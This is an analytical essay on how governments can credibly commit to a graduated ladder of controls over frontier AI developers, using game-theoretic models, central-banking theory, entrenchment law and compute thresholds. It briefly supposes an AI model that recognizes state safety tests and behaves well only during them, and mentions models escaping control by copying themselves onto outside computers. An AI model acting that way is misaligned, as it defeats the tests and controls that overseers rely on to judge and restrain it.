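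A crisis makes the promise harder to keep. Barro and Gordon expect governments at war to care less about the future and to gain more from surprises, and both push inflation up. In the disclosure game, if an emergency raises the value of seizure from 6 to 12, δ must be at least 0.73 for the promise to hold, and a penalty would have to exceed 8. A penalty that seemed large enough when the legislature set it could therefore be far too small in an emergency.

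Other companies and allied governments give the state a reason to keep its promise, because they will still be there after a takeover. If seizing one developer would lead three others to hide their discoveries, the state would lose 9 a year instead of 3, and the threshold in the emergency would fall from 0.73 to 0.47. Allies who rely on American models would also have reason to doubt Washington's next promise. This protection is strongest when several developers are close to the frontier. If the state seizes the clear leader and no longer needs the others, their distrust does it little harm.

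An audience can punish a government for breaking a promise only if it can see the breach. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules so that it is "obvious when a policymaker deviates from the policy". The Trump administration's testing framework is unpublished, so if officials departed from it, other developers and allied governments would have no text to compare with what they did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies the White House consulted were essentially relying on memory for what the framework contained.

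### When the state threatens and then does nothing

The flood-plain problem arises when a developer becomes too valuable to stop. A state might threaten to block any model that fails its safety test. A developer can hold its model back until the test is done, or sell it first to hospitals, banks and the armed forces. The numbers for this example are also invented.

| Outcome | Developer gets | State gets |
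|---|---|---|
| Developer waits for the test | 3 | 4 |
| Developer rushes, state blocks the model | 0 | 1 |
| Developer rushes, state lets it continue | 5 | 2 |

Once the model is in use everywhere, blocking it would disrupt its customers. The state's payoff is 2 if it lets the model continue and 1 if it blocks it, so it lets the model continue. The developer counts on this and rushes. If the state faced a penalty above 1 for not blocking the model, its threat would be believable and the developer would wait.

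In the disclosure game, both sides gain from a binding promise, so developers have a reason to lobby for one. In this game, however, the developer gets 5 if the state gives way and only 3 if the threat is believable. Companies will therefore probably support the parts of a ladder that restrain the state and resist the parts that oblige it to act. A developer can also strengthen its position by winning more customers.

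The restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 are mixed evidence on whether a government would keep a block in place. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that by June 15, three days after the restrictions began, a group of cybersecurity executives and experts was asking the administration to lift them, saying they could help America's adversaries. Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal at the end of the month showed how hard the restrictions were to maintain when comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But the government did act, and it got more safeguards before it relented. Blocking a model that hospitals had used for a year would be a much harder test than blocking one that was three days old.

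A state can build a reputation for carrying out its threats by making an example of one company. But if it has not published the triggers for such action, other developers cannot tell how to avoid the same treatment, and the state's promises of restraint become less believable. If the state blocks a model for meeting a condition published in advance, developers learn that the state will act and that it waits for the trigger.

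### Where the comparison with inflation breaks down

In Barro and Gordon's model, the public consists of millions of people who can only forecast what the government will do. Frontier developers are few, and they can bargain with the government, lobby it or withhold their cooperation. This could help a promise to hold, because a developer could seriously damage the government's plans if the government broke its word. It could also lead to private deals that nobody else can rely on.

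Central banks also make decisions several times a year, so the public soon has a long record to judge them by. A government might take over an AI developer once in a generation, or never. Developers would have to judge it by how it handled milder controls, such as whether it kept reported information confidential or ended a restriction on the promised date. They could learn something about its habits this way, but much less about how it would behave with far more at stake.

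Inflation also has a published figure, but there is no equivalent for whether a state was right to restrict a company. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the June controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with its model's weaknesses. A day later, Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, raised the possibility that the danger was a pretext. Barro and Gordon consider a similar difficulty, in which the public cannot tell whether high inflation came from the government or from bad luck. People then withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes some level, which sometimes punishes a government that has kept its word. A state that seized a developer on good but secret evidence could lose trust in the same way, and if officials expect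 distrust whatever they do, they have less reason to keep to the ladder.

Part of the theory applies even without an agreed measure of success. Developers will change what they do today if they have some idea of how officials will respond to a crisis. Kydland and Prescott similarly suspected that oil companies were holding back investment in new supplies because they feared later price controls and confiscatory taxes.

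Kydland and Prescott's remedy is harder to apply to AI. They suggested slowing the government down, though handing the decision to an independent authority is another way to reduce the temptation. Congress would write the rules for monetary and fiscal policy, and any change would take effect only after two years. They wanted the rules to be hard to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception does little harm in monetary policy, where most decisions are routine. But the upper rungs of an AI ladder exist only for emergencies, so the same exception would release the government from its promise in the cases the promise was meant to cover.

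## When is it better to leave a government free to decide?

An emergency exception weakens a promise, but a promise with no exceptions can do more harm than no promise. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, gives the example of a central bank ordered to hold inflation at 2 percent. Nobody would want the bank to follow that order during a bank run or a war. A careful government would let the bank miss the target when circumstances justify it, but those circumstances might come to include the government's own re-election.

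Listing the acceptable exceptions helps, but no list can cover crises that nobody has imagined. Under the illustrative ladder, a model that recognized the state's tests and behaved well during them would never trigger a block on release, so officials who followed the ladder would have to allow its sale.

Economists call an agreement with gaps of this kind an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee every situation and courts cannot enforce terms that depend on facts they cannot check. It therefore matters who decides in situations the contract does not cover. For a ladder of state controls, that would usually be the executive, which already holds general emergency powers. Halac and Yared (2014) see the same difficulty in constitutional limits on public spending. Such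 limits cannot be written to cover every shock, so it may be best to leave governments some freedom even though they tend to overspend.

### A promise that gives way at a price

In a 1992 model, Lohmann looked for an arrangement between an unbreakable rule and no rule. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it keeps the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed political penalty. When a shock to the economy is small, the two disagree only slightly about the response, so the government would lose more than it gained by overruling the banker. The public expects this, so it expects low inflation. When a shock is extreme, the government would gain more than it lost by stepping in. The banker knows this and gives way just far enough that overruling would no longer leave the government better off.

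Geraats (2005), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, writes out the condition for a simplified version. The government leaves the bank alone as long as

d²/2 ≤ C

where d is the gap, in percentage points, between the inflation the bank would choose and the inflation the government wants, and C is the cost of overruling. If C is 0.5, the bank can differ from the government by up to 1 point. To give it 2 points of freedom, C has to rise to 2.

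Lohmann proves that the best penalty for a government that overrules its central banker is above zero but finite. She assumes that both sides see the economic shock and know the penalty, so the banker can work out exactly how much to concede and the government never has to overrule the banker. Geraats notes that the government might overrule the banker if the banker were unsure what the government wanted.

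This makes it harder to judge a ladder by its record. If a safety agency softened its findings whenever the president seemed ready to set the law aside, the record would show perfect compliance even though the law had made little difference in the cases that mattered.

### How costly should an override be?

Officials can win concessions from a banker but not from a written trigger, so if they find the trigger intolerable, they have to break the rule. Suppose that the severity of an AI crisis, s, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and that officials who abandon the ladder gain s²/100 but incur a penalty of 25, perhaps in lost votes. The gain exceeds the penalty when s is above 50, so they abandon the ladder in half of all crises. Raising the penalty to 50 reduces that share to about 29 percent, and raising it to 100 reduces it to zero.

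A higher penalty for override looks better so far, but some departures from the ladder are right. Suppose the country gains whatever the officials gain from a departure, minus 16 points of damage that the officials ignore. The damage arises because developers and allies will trust the government's next promise less. Suppose also that the officials alone bear the penalty for override. Leaving the ladder is then good for the country whenever s is above 40.

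| Cost of override | Officials leave when s is above | Share of crises in which they leave | Share in which they stay but should leave | Average net gain to the country per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 17.3 |
| 16 | 40 | 60% | 0% | 21.6 |
| 25 | 50 | 50% | 10% | 21.2 |
| 50 | 71 | 29% | 31% | 16.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 60% | 0 |

The best penalty for leaving the ladder is 16, because it makes officials bear exactly the damage they would otherwise ignore. A penalty of 50 is slightly worse for the country than no penalty. At 100 the ladder is perfectly credible, but officials keep to it even in the worst crisis, when leaving would bring a net gain of 84.

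These results depend on how much damage a broken promise does. If the damage were 60 instead of 16, the country would lose about 27 points per crisis on average under complete freedom, and even a ladder that nobody could leave would be better.

### Escape clauses

An escape clause permits departure from a rule under stated conditions and for a stated penalty. Ideally the penalty would be low for justified departures and high for all others. In Lohmann's 2003 account, this is possible because the penalty comes from an audience that watches the rule and can punish a breach. Voters can punish a government severely, but there are too many of them to coordinate on a long list of acceptable excuses, which a small expert audience can do. Every year from 1973 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced a target for the money supply. It regularly missed the target, explained why to the specialists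 who followed it, and kept its reputation.

The expert audience for an AI ladder would be other developers, allied governments and outside researchers. If the evidence for a departure stayed secret, they would have to treat good and bad departures alike, as in the table.

Lohmann also recommends giving an institution a *Sollbruchstelle*, the German engineering term for a part designed to break first under stress to protect the rest of the machine. For example, Congress might let officials skip the waiting period before temporary management but still hold them to the end date and the owners' right to compensation. A government that had to act within hours could then break one provision and leave the rest of the law in force.

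Escape clauses also have a weakness, because the expectation that a government will use one can help cause it to do so. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, found this in a model of governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost. Workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages in advance. Firms then employ fewer people, and the government devalues to bring employment back up.

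In one of Obstfeld's examples, the best arrangement has a 13.5 percent chance of devaluation in each period. The same political penalty can also produce a second outcome, in which people expect devaluation more often and its chance is 44.6 percent. Obstfeld's measure of loss is 1.90 in the good outcome, 2.65 in the bad one, and 2.16 with an exchange rate that can never change, so adding the escape clause could make things better or worse. Only the good outcome exists when the government has little to gain from a surprise and is fairly reluctant to accommodate what people expect.

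Developers who expected a takeover could similarly help bring one about. Besides hiding capabilities, as in the disclosure game, they might move model weights abroad, which would make the crisis more dangerous. The table leaves this out because it treats the severity of a crisis as independent of what developers expect. Obstfeld adds the practical objection that choosing the right cost requires detailed knowledge of the economy that nobody has. Anyone setting such a cost for AI would know even less.

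### When only officials can see the danger

In an AI crisis, officials may have evidence that the legislature and the public cannot see, such as an intelligence report on a stolen model. They may also be too inclined to intervene. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this combination in household saving. Savers value freedom because they will learn more about their needs later, but they also expect to be tempted to overspend. The paper works out which choices they should rule out in advance. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and under some conditions it needs nothing else.

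*A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrects two results in the original paper. It shows that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a penalty that destroys value without benefiting anyone, and that this penalty can fall even on savers with the most urgent need for cash. A fixed limit may therefore work better if those bound by it can exceed it by accepting a penalty.

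*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) reaches a similar answer for central banks. In the model, the central bank shares society's goals, and in each period it alone observes how much good a monetary stimulus would do. It is still tempted to claim every time that the economy needs one. The best rule is a cap on inflation, below which the bank is free to choose. The stronger the temptation is compared with the value of the bank's private information, the lower the cap should be. If the temptation is strong enough and the information matters little, the bank should have no discretion.

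Athey and colleagues prove that the best rule does not need to track the bank's past claims or punish it for false alarms, provided that each period's shock is unrelated to the last and the probabilities of different shocks meet a technical condition. They also give examples where the technical condition fails and the best rule does depend on history. Their result applies less safely to AI, where one incident may well be a sign of the next.

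An example with invented numbers shows why a cap helps. Suppose the right amount of state control in a crisis is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (none) to 10 (takeover). Only officials know the right amount, and they always want 2 points more, up to the maximum of 10. The harm is the square of the gap between the control they impose and the right amount.

- If officials choose freely, the average harm is about 3.5.
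- If the law fixes the response at 5, it is about 8.3.
- If officials may choose anything up to 8, it falls to about 2.9, and no other cap does better.

On the illustrative ladder, a cap like this might allow temporary management but rule out a permanent takeover. If officials wanted 5 points too much instead of 2, the best cap would be 5. They would choose 5 every time, so the cap would amount to a fixed rule.

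A cap on intervention suits officials who are likely to overreach. Officials who would rather overlook a failed test need a floor, meaning a minimum response they must make. The minimum for savers is a floor of this kind, as are compulsory schooling laws, to which Amador and colleagues extend the argument in a 2003 draft. A legislature that fears both failures needs a cap and a floor, which together leave officials less room to use what they know.

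Another option is to check what officials say they know. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* adds an audit to this kind of model. If the burden of an audit is low enough, the best rule lets the decision-maker choose freely up to a threshold. A decision-maker who needs to go well beyond it can request an audit and then take whatever action the evidence justifies. When the burden is higher, it may be better to audit only intermediate actions. In an AI emergency, the main burden would probably be delay. A legislature could reduce the delay by letting officials act first and requiring an audit within days, although the audit could not undo everything they had done in the meantime.

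### How extreme could an AI crisis be?

In the override example, a penalty of 100 was enough to stop officials from ever abandoning the ladder only because crisis severity stopped at 100. If severity were spread evenly from 0 to 200, officials would abandon the same ladder in half of all crises. Anyone designing a ladder therefore has to ask which crises would lead officials to override it and how likely those crises are.

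Central banking offers some theoretical guidance. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998) show in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness* that a government should bind itself less tightly when the shocks to its economy are more variable. The evidence for this is thin. When they tested four influences on central banks in 19 industrial countries, the variability of shocks had no statistically significant effect.

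The most extreme cases matter especially. A distribution of crisis severity has a thick tail if the probability of more severe crises falls only slowly. Suppose that every crisis has a severity of at least 10, and that each doubling of severity halves the chance of a crisis at least that bad. If officials still gain s²/100 from abandoning the ladder in a crisis of severity s, they abandon it in 20 percent of crises when the penalty for doing so is 25, in 10 percent when it is 100, and in 5 percent when it is 400. Quadrupling the penalty only halves the failures, and no finite penalty eliminates them.

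Extreme outcomes may well be more likely with AI than with monetary policy. Most recessions end within a few years, and central banks have dealt with many of them. A model that escaped its developer's control could copy itself, and hospitals, banks and power companies may all depend on the same model, so a single fault could disrupt them all at once. Someone might also use a model to help make a biological weapon, and the resulting epidemic could spread. The difference is one of degree, since bank runs also spread and hyperinflation has destroyed whole currencies.

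Nobody knows how likely extreme AI incidents are. The incidents of 2026, such as the visa applications and the break-in at Hugging Face, fell far short of a catastrophe, and we can't infer much from them about the worst cases. The models are also changing so quickly that next year's incidents may not resemble this year's. Lohmann warned that even central bankers, who have decades of data, often don't know which probabilities apply.

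Officials would also have to decide before they knew how severe a crisis was. Suppose a ladder had an override cost of 50 and the true severity were 40. Officials who knew this would keep to the ladder, but if they estimated the severity at 80 from the first reports, they would abandon it. A ladder could therefore fail more often than the true severity of crises would suggest, particularly if frightening reports arrive faster than reassuring ones.

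## Can a law passed today bind a later government?

The override examples rest on the assumption that officials face consequences for leaving the ladder. The obvious way to create those consequences is to write the ladder into a statute, but how well that works depends on who wants to leave. The law treats a president who finds the ladder inconvenient very differently from a new Congress that no longer agrees with it.

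A statute binds the president and everyone who works for the president until Congress repeals it. If the statute let the government manage a company for 90 days, administrators who stayed for 91 would be breaking the law, and the company could go to court. But a president may claim a constitutional power that no statute can remove, or find another law that achieves the same result. An exclusive-means clause, which makes one statute the only lawful way to take a given action, would stop the president from using other laws instead.

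Congress doesn't need a detour, because it can change the statute itself.

### The rule against entrenchment

Under the traditional rule, no legislature can entrench a statute, meaning protect it from repeal by later legislatures. The English jurist William Blackstone explained in 1765 that Parliament "acknowledges no superior upon earth", and an earlier Parliament that could bind the present one would be its superior. The laws that united England with Scotland (1706) and then with Ireland (1800) were written to be permanent, but Victorian Parliaments passed laws that departed from both. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey concluded in 1885 that Parliament could change any law.

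American law starts from the same rule but treats completed deals differently. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Justice David Souter traced the difference to an 1810 case in which one Georgia legislature had granted land and a later one tried to take it back. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature may repeal any general law its predecessors passed, but held that it could not undo what people had already done under that law. By this reasoning, Congress could repeal a ladder for the future but would find it harder to escape a contract the government had signed while the ladder was in force.

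Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that the traditional rule has no good basis and that Congress should be free to bind its successors. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. A later simple majority could repeal the added clause and then the ban, so the clause must also require a two-thirds majority for its own repeal. They see nothing impossible about entrenching a law this way.

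Posner and Vermeule's best argument against the rule that one legislature cannot bind another concerns sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. Nobody thinks these clauses unconstitutional, yet they also constrain a later Congress, which must act to keep the law in force. Posner and Vermeule also find it odd to defend the rule by appealing to tradition, since that lets past legislatures bind the present one. They think entrenching laws against repeal would be useful, since a lender might charge a government less interest if defaulting required a supermajority vote.

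Few scholars accepted the argument. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) defended the traditional rule in a long reply, *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, and other defenders argue that the Constitution's text, history and structure together forbid entrenchment. Entrenchment also raises a problem of fairness, because 51 senators could help pass a law that 66 of their successors could not repeal. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, thinks scholars have made little progress in resolving the conflict between stable law and majority rule.

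The theory has a more practical weakness for a ladder, because Posner and Vermeule say that an entrenched law would bind the later legislature but take no position on whether courts should enforce it. A developer deciding whether to trust the ladder would care a great deal about enforcement. A later Congress could also leave the ladder untouched and redefine "frontier developer" so that the law covered nobody. Posner and Vermeule reply that judges deal with such evasions all the time, which is true, but the law's protection would again depend on the judges. Since the Supreme Court treats the traditional rule as settled, anyone drafting a ladder should assume that a simple majority can repeal it.

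The National Emergencies Act of 1976 already has a milder form of protection. A later law overrides it only by referring to the Act and declaring that it does so. A similar clause in a ladder would make it harder to gut the law with a vague sentence deep in a defense spending bill. Congress could still repeal the ladder, but it would have to do so openly.

### Why ordinary statutes last anyway

Most statutes need no special protection to outlive the Congress that passed them. A repeal must pass the House and the Senate, where opponents can usually demand 60 votes to end debate, and then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses. Political scientists call these stages veto points because opponents can stop a change at any of them.

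A later government that wants to repeal a law still has to draft the repeal, find time for it and defend it in public. Posner and Vermeule give the example of a majority that would let builders destroy a habitat if no law protected it, but does not want to be seen repealing the Endangered Species Act. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this "functional" entrenchment, which makes repeal politically difficult, and distinguish it from formal entrenchment. They find only an "uneasy case" for policing formal entrenchment while tolerating the functional kind.

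People also gain a stake in a law over time. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines a theory by the legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn about why some statutes become almost constitutional. In their account, such statutes come from successful social movements, and the agencies that carry them out help to entrench them. Very few people would have a stake in an AI ladder in its first year. After ten years, there might be inspectors and auditors whose jobs depended on it, and developers that had spent heavily on compliance would not want Congress to excuse a newer rival.

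None of this fully explains why a president with the support of Congress and the voters would obey a law that stood in the way. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) raises this question about constitutions. Writers often compare a constitution to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens, and Levinson asks what serves as the ropes. He answers that powerful groups may accept limits on themselves because they benefit from the arrangement as a whole. Chafetz replies that people also feel a moral obligation to accept what their community has decided.

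A party that expects to lose office from time to time has a reason to respect limits on seizing AI companies, since the same limits will restrain its opponents. It loses that reason, as a player does in the final round of a repeated game, if it believes that AI would keep it in power for good.

The comparison with Ulysses may also make lawmakers look more self-restraining than they are. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster partly retracts his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and he points out that Ulysses also restrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

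If Elster is right, a ladder that one party passes shortly before losing an election mainly restrains the other party, which will not feel that it made the promise. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay before new rules take effect would help, because legislators who don't know who will be president by then have more reason to write terms they could accept whichever party wins.

In a one-party state, even a well-drafted ladder of rules would do little to restrain the leadership. The Chinese Communist Party controls the government, legislature and courts, so no independent judge could order it to follow the rules. A ladder could still be useful as an instruction to subordinates. If China adopted the proposal by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues to tie developers' safety thresholds to its emergency system, companies and local officials would know what to do when a model crossed a threshold, and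 their superiors could punish them for doing nothing. Subordinates would then be less likely to hold back from acting, but developers would have little protection from the central leadership.

### Contracts that make the government pay

Even if Congress can always repeal the ladder, the drafters can make departing from it expensive. *Winstar* shows how a contract can do this. In the early 1980s, about 435 American savings and loan institutions, or "thrifts", failed within three years, and the federal fund that insured their deposits was running out of money. Regulators persuaded healthier institutions and outside investors to take over failing thrifts. In return, the buyers could count a paper asset called supervisory goodwill toward their required capital reserves. This goodwill was the amount by which the purchase price exceeded the fair value of the identifiable assets.

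In 1989 Congress prohibited the practice. Three thrifts sued. Regulators had seized and liquidated two of them for holding too little capital. Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The thrifts had not asked for an exemption from the new law, and Justice Souter did not question Congress's power to pass it. His opinion treated the contracts as a kind of insurance, in which the government had agreed to cover the losses if the rules changed.

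The government relied partly on the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it from paying damages when a "public and general" law, such as a wartime ban on shipping, happens to prevent it from keeping a contract. The defense failed. Three justices thought the 1989 law was not public and general, because a substantial effect of the law was to get the government out of bad bargains. Those three and a fourth held that the defense would fail even if the law were public and general, because everyone could foresee a change in the rules and the contracts had already settled who would pay for one.

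A government could offer AI developers a similar contract. The state would promise to keep to the ladder if a company admitted inspectors and reported dangerous capabilities, and would pay damages if a later law broke that promise. The contract should explicitly assign the risk of legal change to the government. Otherwise an emergency law covering every AI developer might well qualify as public and general, and the company would get no damages.

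Damages arrive slowly, however, and the officials who broke the promise do not pay them. The *Winstar* ruling came seven years after the law that broke the contracts, and it settled only that the government was liable. Such a contract also protects only against the government going too far. It may even make the government too lenient, because fear of a huge bill is another reason to leave a dangerous company alone. Compensating owners after a takeover has a similar effect, since it makes the state's power more expensive to use without removing it.

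### Majorities that rise with each extension

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman designed a procedure for the aftermath of terrorist attacks that would make emergency powers harder to keep the longer they last. The president could act alone for a week or two while the legislature considered the matter. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

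At the highest threshold of this "supermajoritarian escalator", 21 of 100 senators could end the emergency. Bruce Ackerman expects presidents to foresee this and use their powers more carefully from the start. He also thinks the escalator would help doubtful legislators, who could vote for the emergency at first, when it would pass anyway, and against it later without looking weak. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A majority can extend a state of emergency for up to three months, and any further extension needs 60 percent. When Ackerman wrote, however, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats in parliament, so it could have passed extensions on its own.

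Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that legislators would behave so sensibly. They argue that once a special emergency procedure exists, politicians will find it hard to tell grieving families that an attack was not serious enough to use it. Repeated votes might also push the two sides further apart, though they admit that nobody can know this in advance. They also object that the plan leaves the emergency powers vague and is "short when it needs to be long", because the most useful work against terrorism is narrow and constant.

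This last objection is even stronger for AI. If someone steals a model's weights, they are still stolen six months later, and a minority of senators could force the administrators out while the danger continued. A ladder could reduce this problem by returning the company to supervision when temporary management ends, rather than ending all control.

Bruce Ackerman acknowledges that the escalator would be an ordinary statute in the United States, and that "there is nothing to stop a later Congress from repealing it". If 75 senators voted for an extension that needed 80, they could then repeal the whole procedure with a simple majority. He hopes that some of them would hesitate to openly attack a law written in calmer times, and that the law would grow stronger each time it survived. That is plausible a year into an emergency, but less so in the first weeks, when fear is greatest. By his own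 account, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act by overwhelming margins immediately after September 11.

Bruce Ackerman's legal defense of the escalator doesn't transfer easily to AI either. Detaining people without the usual right to a judge requires Congress to suspend habeas corpus, which the Constitution allows only in a rebellion or invasion. Ackerman argues that Congress may require more than a simple majority to use such an exceptional power. He doesn't think it may do so for ordinary powers such as taxation, and in the 1990s he campaigned against a rule requiring a 60 percent vote for tax increases. Control of an AI company would probably rest on the power to regulate commerce, which Congress uses constantly. By his reasoning, a statute requiring supermajorities for AI would be harder to defend.

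### Expiry dates

Automatic expiry is legally much safer, since Congress routinely puts end dates in statutes. If nobody acts, the power ends. Anyone who wants to keep it has to win a new vote and get past the veto points that usually protect existing laws from repeal. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months with no renewal, and Bruce Ackerman reports that none of the roughly ninety men who held the office broke the rule.

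Modern governments usually allow states of emergency to be renewed, and renewal can become routine. Israel's last for at most a year, but a simple majority can renew them, and in 2004 the country had been under one since its foundation. A strict limit, however, can end the state of emergency before the crisis is over. Poland allows 90 days and a single extension of 60. Bruce Ackerman calls such a gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness".

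Expiry dates therefore suit temporary management and blocks on release, but not every measure. If the duty to report dangerous capabilities expired every few years, developers would have every reason to fight its renewal, and could wait for a divided Congress to let it lapse. James Madison warned in 1790 that "the most violent struggles" would break out as laws approached their end date.

### Reasons

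A duty to give reasons requires officials to explain in writing why they acted, and to provide the evidence, by a deadline. This helps with a question Pelc asks his students, described in his essay *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), about how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Judges and legislators face the same problem in an AI crisis, and without the evidence they cannot tell whether officials departed from the rules for good reason or in a panic.

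Officials can write vague reasons or classify the good ones, and Bruce Ackerman warns that a president can always find a lawyer to stretch the rules. He would give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, and give those committees immediate access to all the documents. The committees would report to the rest of the legislature before each vote on an extension, in secret session if necessary. Opposition members would have a motive to look for abuses, but they would risk blame if they published something that helped an attacker.

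Unlike damages, supermajorities or an end date for state control, this duty can also discourage inaction. The ladder could require officials to explain themselves whenever a trigger is met and they do nothing. A minister who signed a statement that a failed safety test did not matter would take a serious personal risk, but the statement would not stop the model.

### Matching the devices to the ladder

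| Rung | Most suitable device | Main failure it guards against | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | Permanent law that Congress can repeal only expressly | Forbearance | Congress repeals it openly |
| 2. Testing | Published reasons whenever officials skip a required test | Forbearance | The reasons are vague or secret |
| 3. Block on release | Written reasons within days, and expiry unless tests confirm the danger | Overreach | The block expires before the tests are finished |
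| 4. Supervision | Contract with damages if the state exceeds the ladder | Overreach | The money comes years too late |
| 5. Temporary management | Expiry, with a larger majority for each extension | Overreach | A simple majority repeals the requirement |
| 6. Takeover | A fresh vote after a report from an opposition-led committee | Overreach | A frightened legislature approves it anyway |

The upper rungs offer better protection against a state that does too much than against one that does too little, partly because courts find it easier to award money to a company the state has wronged than to help a public the state has failed to protect.

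Drafters could correct some of this by reversing the default on the third rung. A model that failed the state's test would stay off the market automatically, and officials who wanted to release it would have to act and give their reasons. Congress tried something similar in 1985 with the Gramm-Rudman law, which set limits on the federal deficit and required the budget office to withhold any spending that would exceed them. But a simple majority could change the limits, and Posner and Vermeule note that Congress did so several times. Congress could also change the rule for a popular AI model that had failed its test.

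## Should the triggers be precise rules or broad standards?

A law that automatically keeps a model off the market when it fails the state's test works only if it says what counts as failing. The legislature can set a precise rule in advance, such as requiring developers to report any training run above a stated amount of computation. It can also write a broad standard, such as "imminent catastrophic risk", and leave officials or judges to decide what it covers when a case arises.

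Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided, which is before people act for a rule and afterward for a standard. His survey *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives the example of water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide later whether a particular chemical was hazardous. The difference is one of degree, because a standard works almost like a rule if everyone knows that the court will follow a recent government study of dangerous chemicals.

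Rules usually cost more to write. For a rule that lists hazardous chemicals, for example, someone has to research every chemical on the list. Standards cost more to apply, because companies and courts have to work out the answer each time. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time it is applied, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 each time. The rule is cheaper overall once people have applied it more than ten times, so rules are the cheaper choice when cases are frequent.

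A developer that plans a training run or a release has to ask whether going ahead would give the state new powers over the company. Developers may therefore consult a takeover trigger many times even if the state never acts on it. Kaplow counts the costs to people who have to obey the law, so this weakens the cost argument for a vague trigger, which is that takeovers would be rare and a legislature should think hard about the trigger only if a case arises.

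Credibility also favors rules because, as Kydland and Prescott argued, breaches of a simple rule are easier to see. If the law allows temporary management when mass deaths are "imminent", a president can say that almost any serious incident qualifies, and critics will struggle to prove otherwise. If it requires that a model has copied itself onto outside computers, anyone who learns the facts can tell whether the president obeyed. The most severe interventions have the fewest cases, so their triggers are often hard to define in advance, but they are also where a visible breach matters most. A legislature can ease this conflict by leaving the trigger broad and making its consequences exact, for example by requiring administrators to leave after 90 days.

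### Counting computation

Legislators have mostly chosen computation as their trigger, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Legislation in California, New York and Illinois sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, also uses 10²⁶, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

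A developer can estimate how much computation training will use before it starts, when there is no finished model to test. Regulators can check the estimate against the developer's records, but only if the law gives them access. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of an earlier California bill that used the same threshold mostly defended it as a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

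That bill was vetoed in September 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Much of o1's ability came from computation it used while answering, which a threshold on training computation does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. The threshold was under-inclusive, meaning that it missed models it should have covered. It could also become over-inclusive, because as computation gets cheaper, ordinary companies will cross 10²⁶ with models well behind the frontier, and regulators will have less time for the dangerous ones.

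The total also depends on what counts as training. Suppose one model uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to write practice problems, and a second uses 6 × 10²⁵ to learn from them. If writing the problems counts, the second model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold; otherwise it is well below. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. They expect some companies to manipulate the count to stay just under the threshold, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits that do little for safety.

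A regulator could update the threshold as the technology changes. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint, calls computation "an imperfect proxy" and would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle, eventually replacing it with a definition based on capabilities. The draft federal bill would require yearly recommendations on its definitions starting in 2028. But an agency that can change the threshold every year can also change it specifically to cover one company. Applying changes only to training runs that start afterward would reduce that risk, but models already in training would stay under the old threshold.

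### Measuring the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, would rather base coverage on the company, for example on its yearly spending on AI research or computing. American law already regulates financial firms and insurers this way. Outsiders can also check financial accounts more easily than training records, because auditors already examine the accounts.

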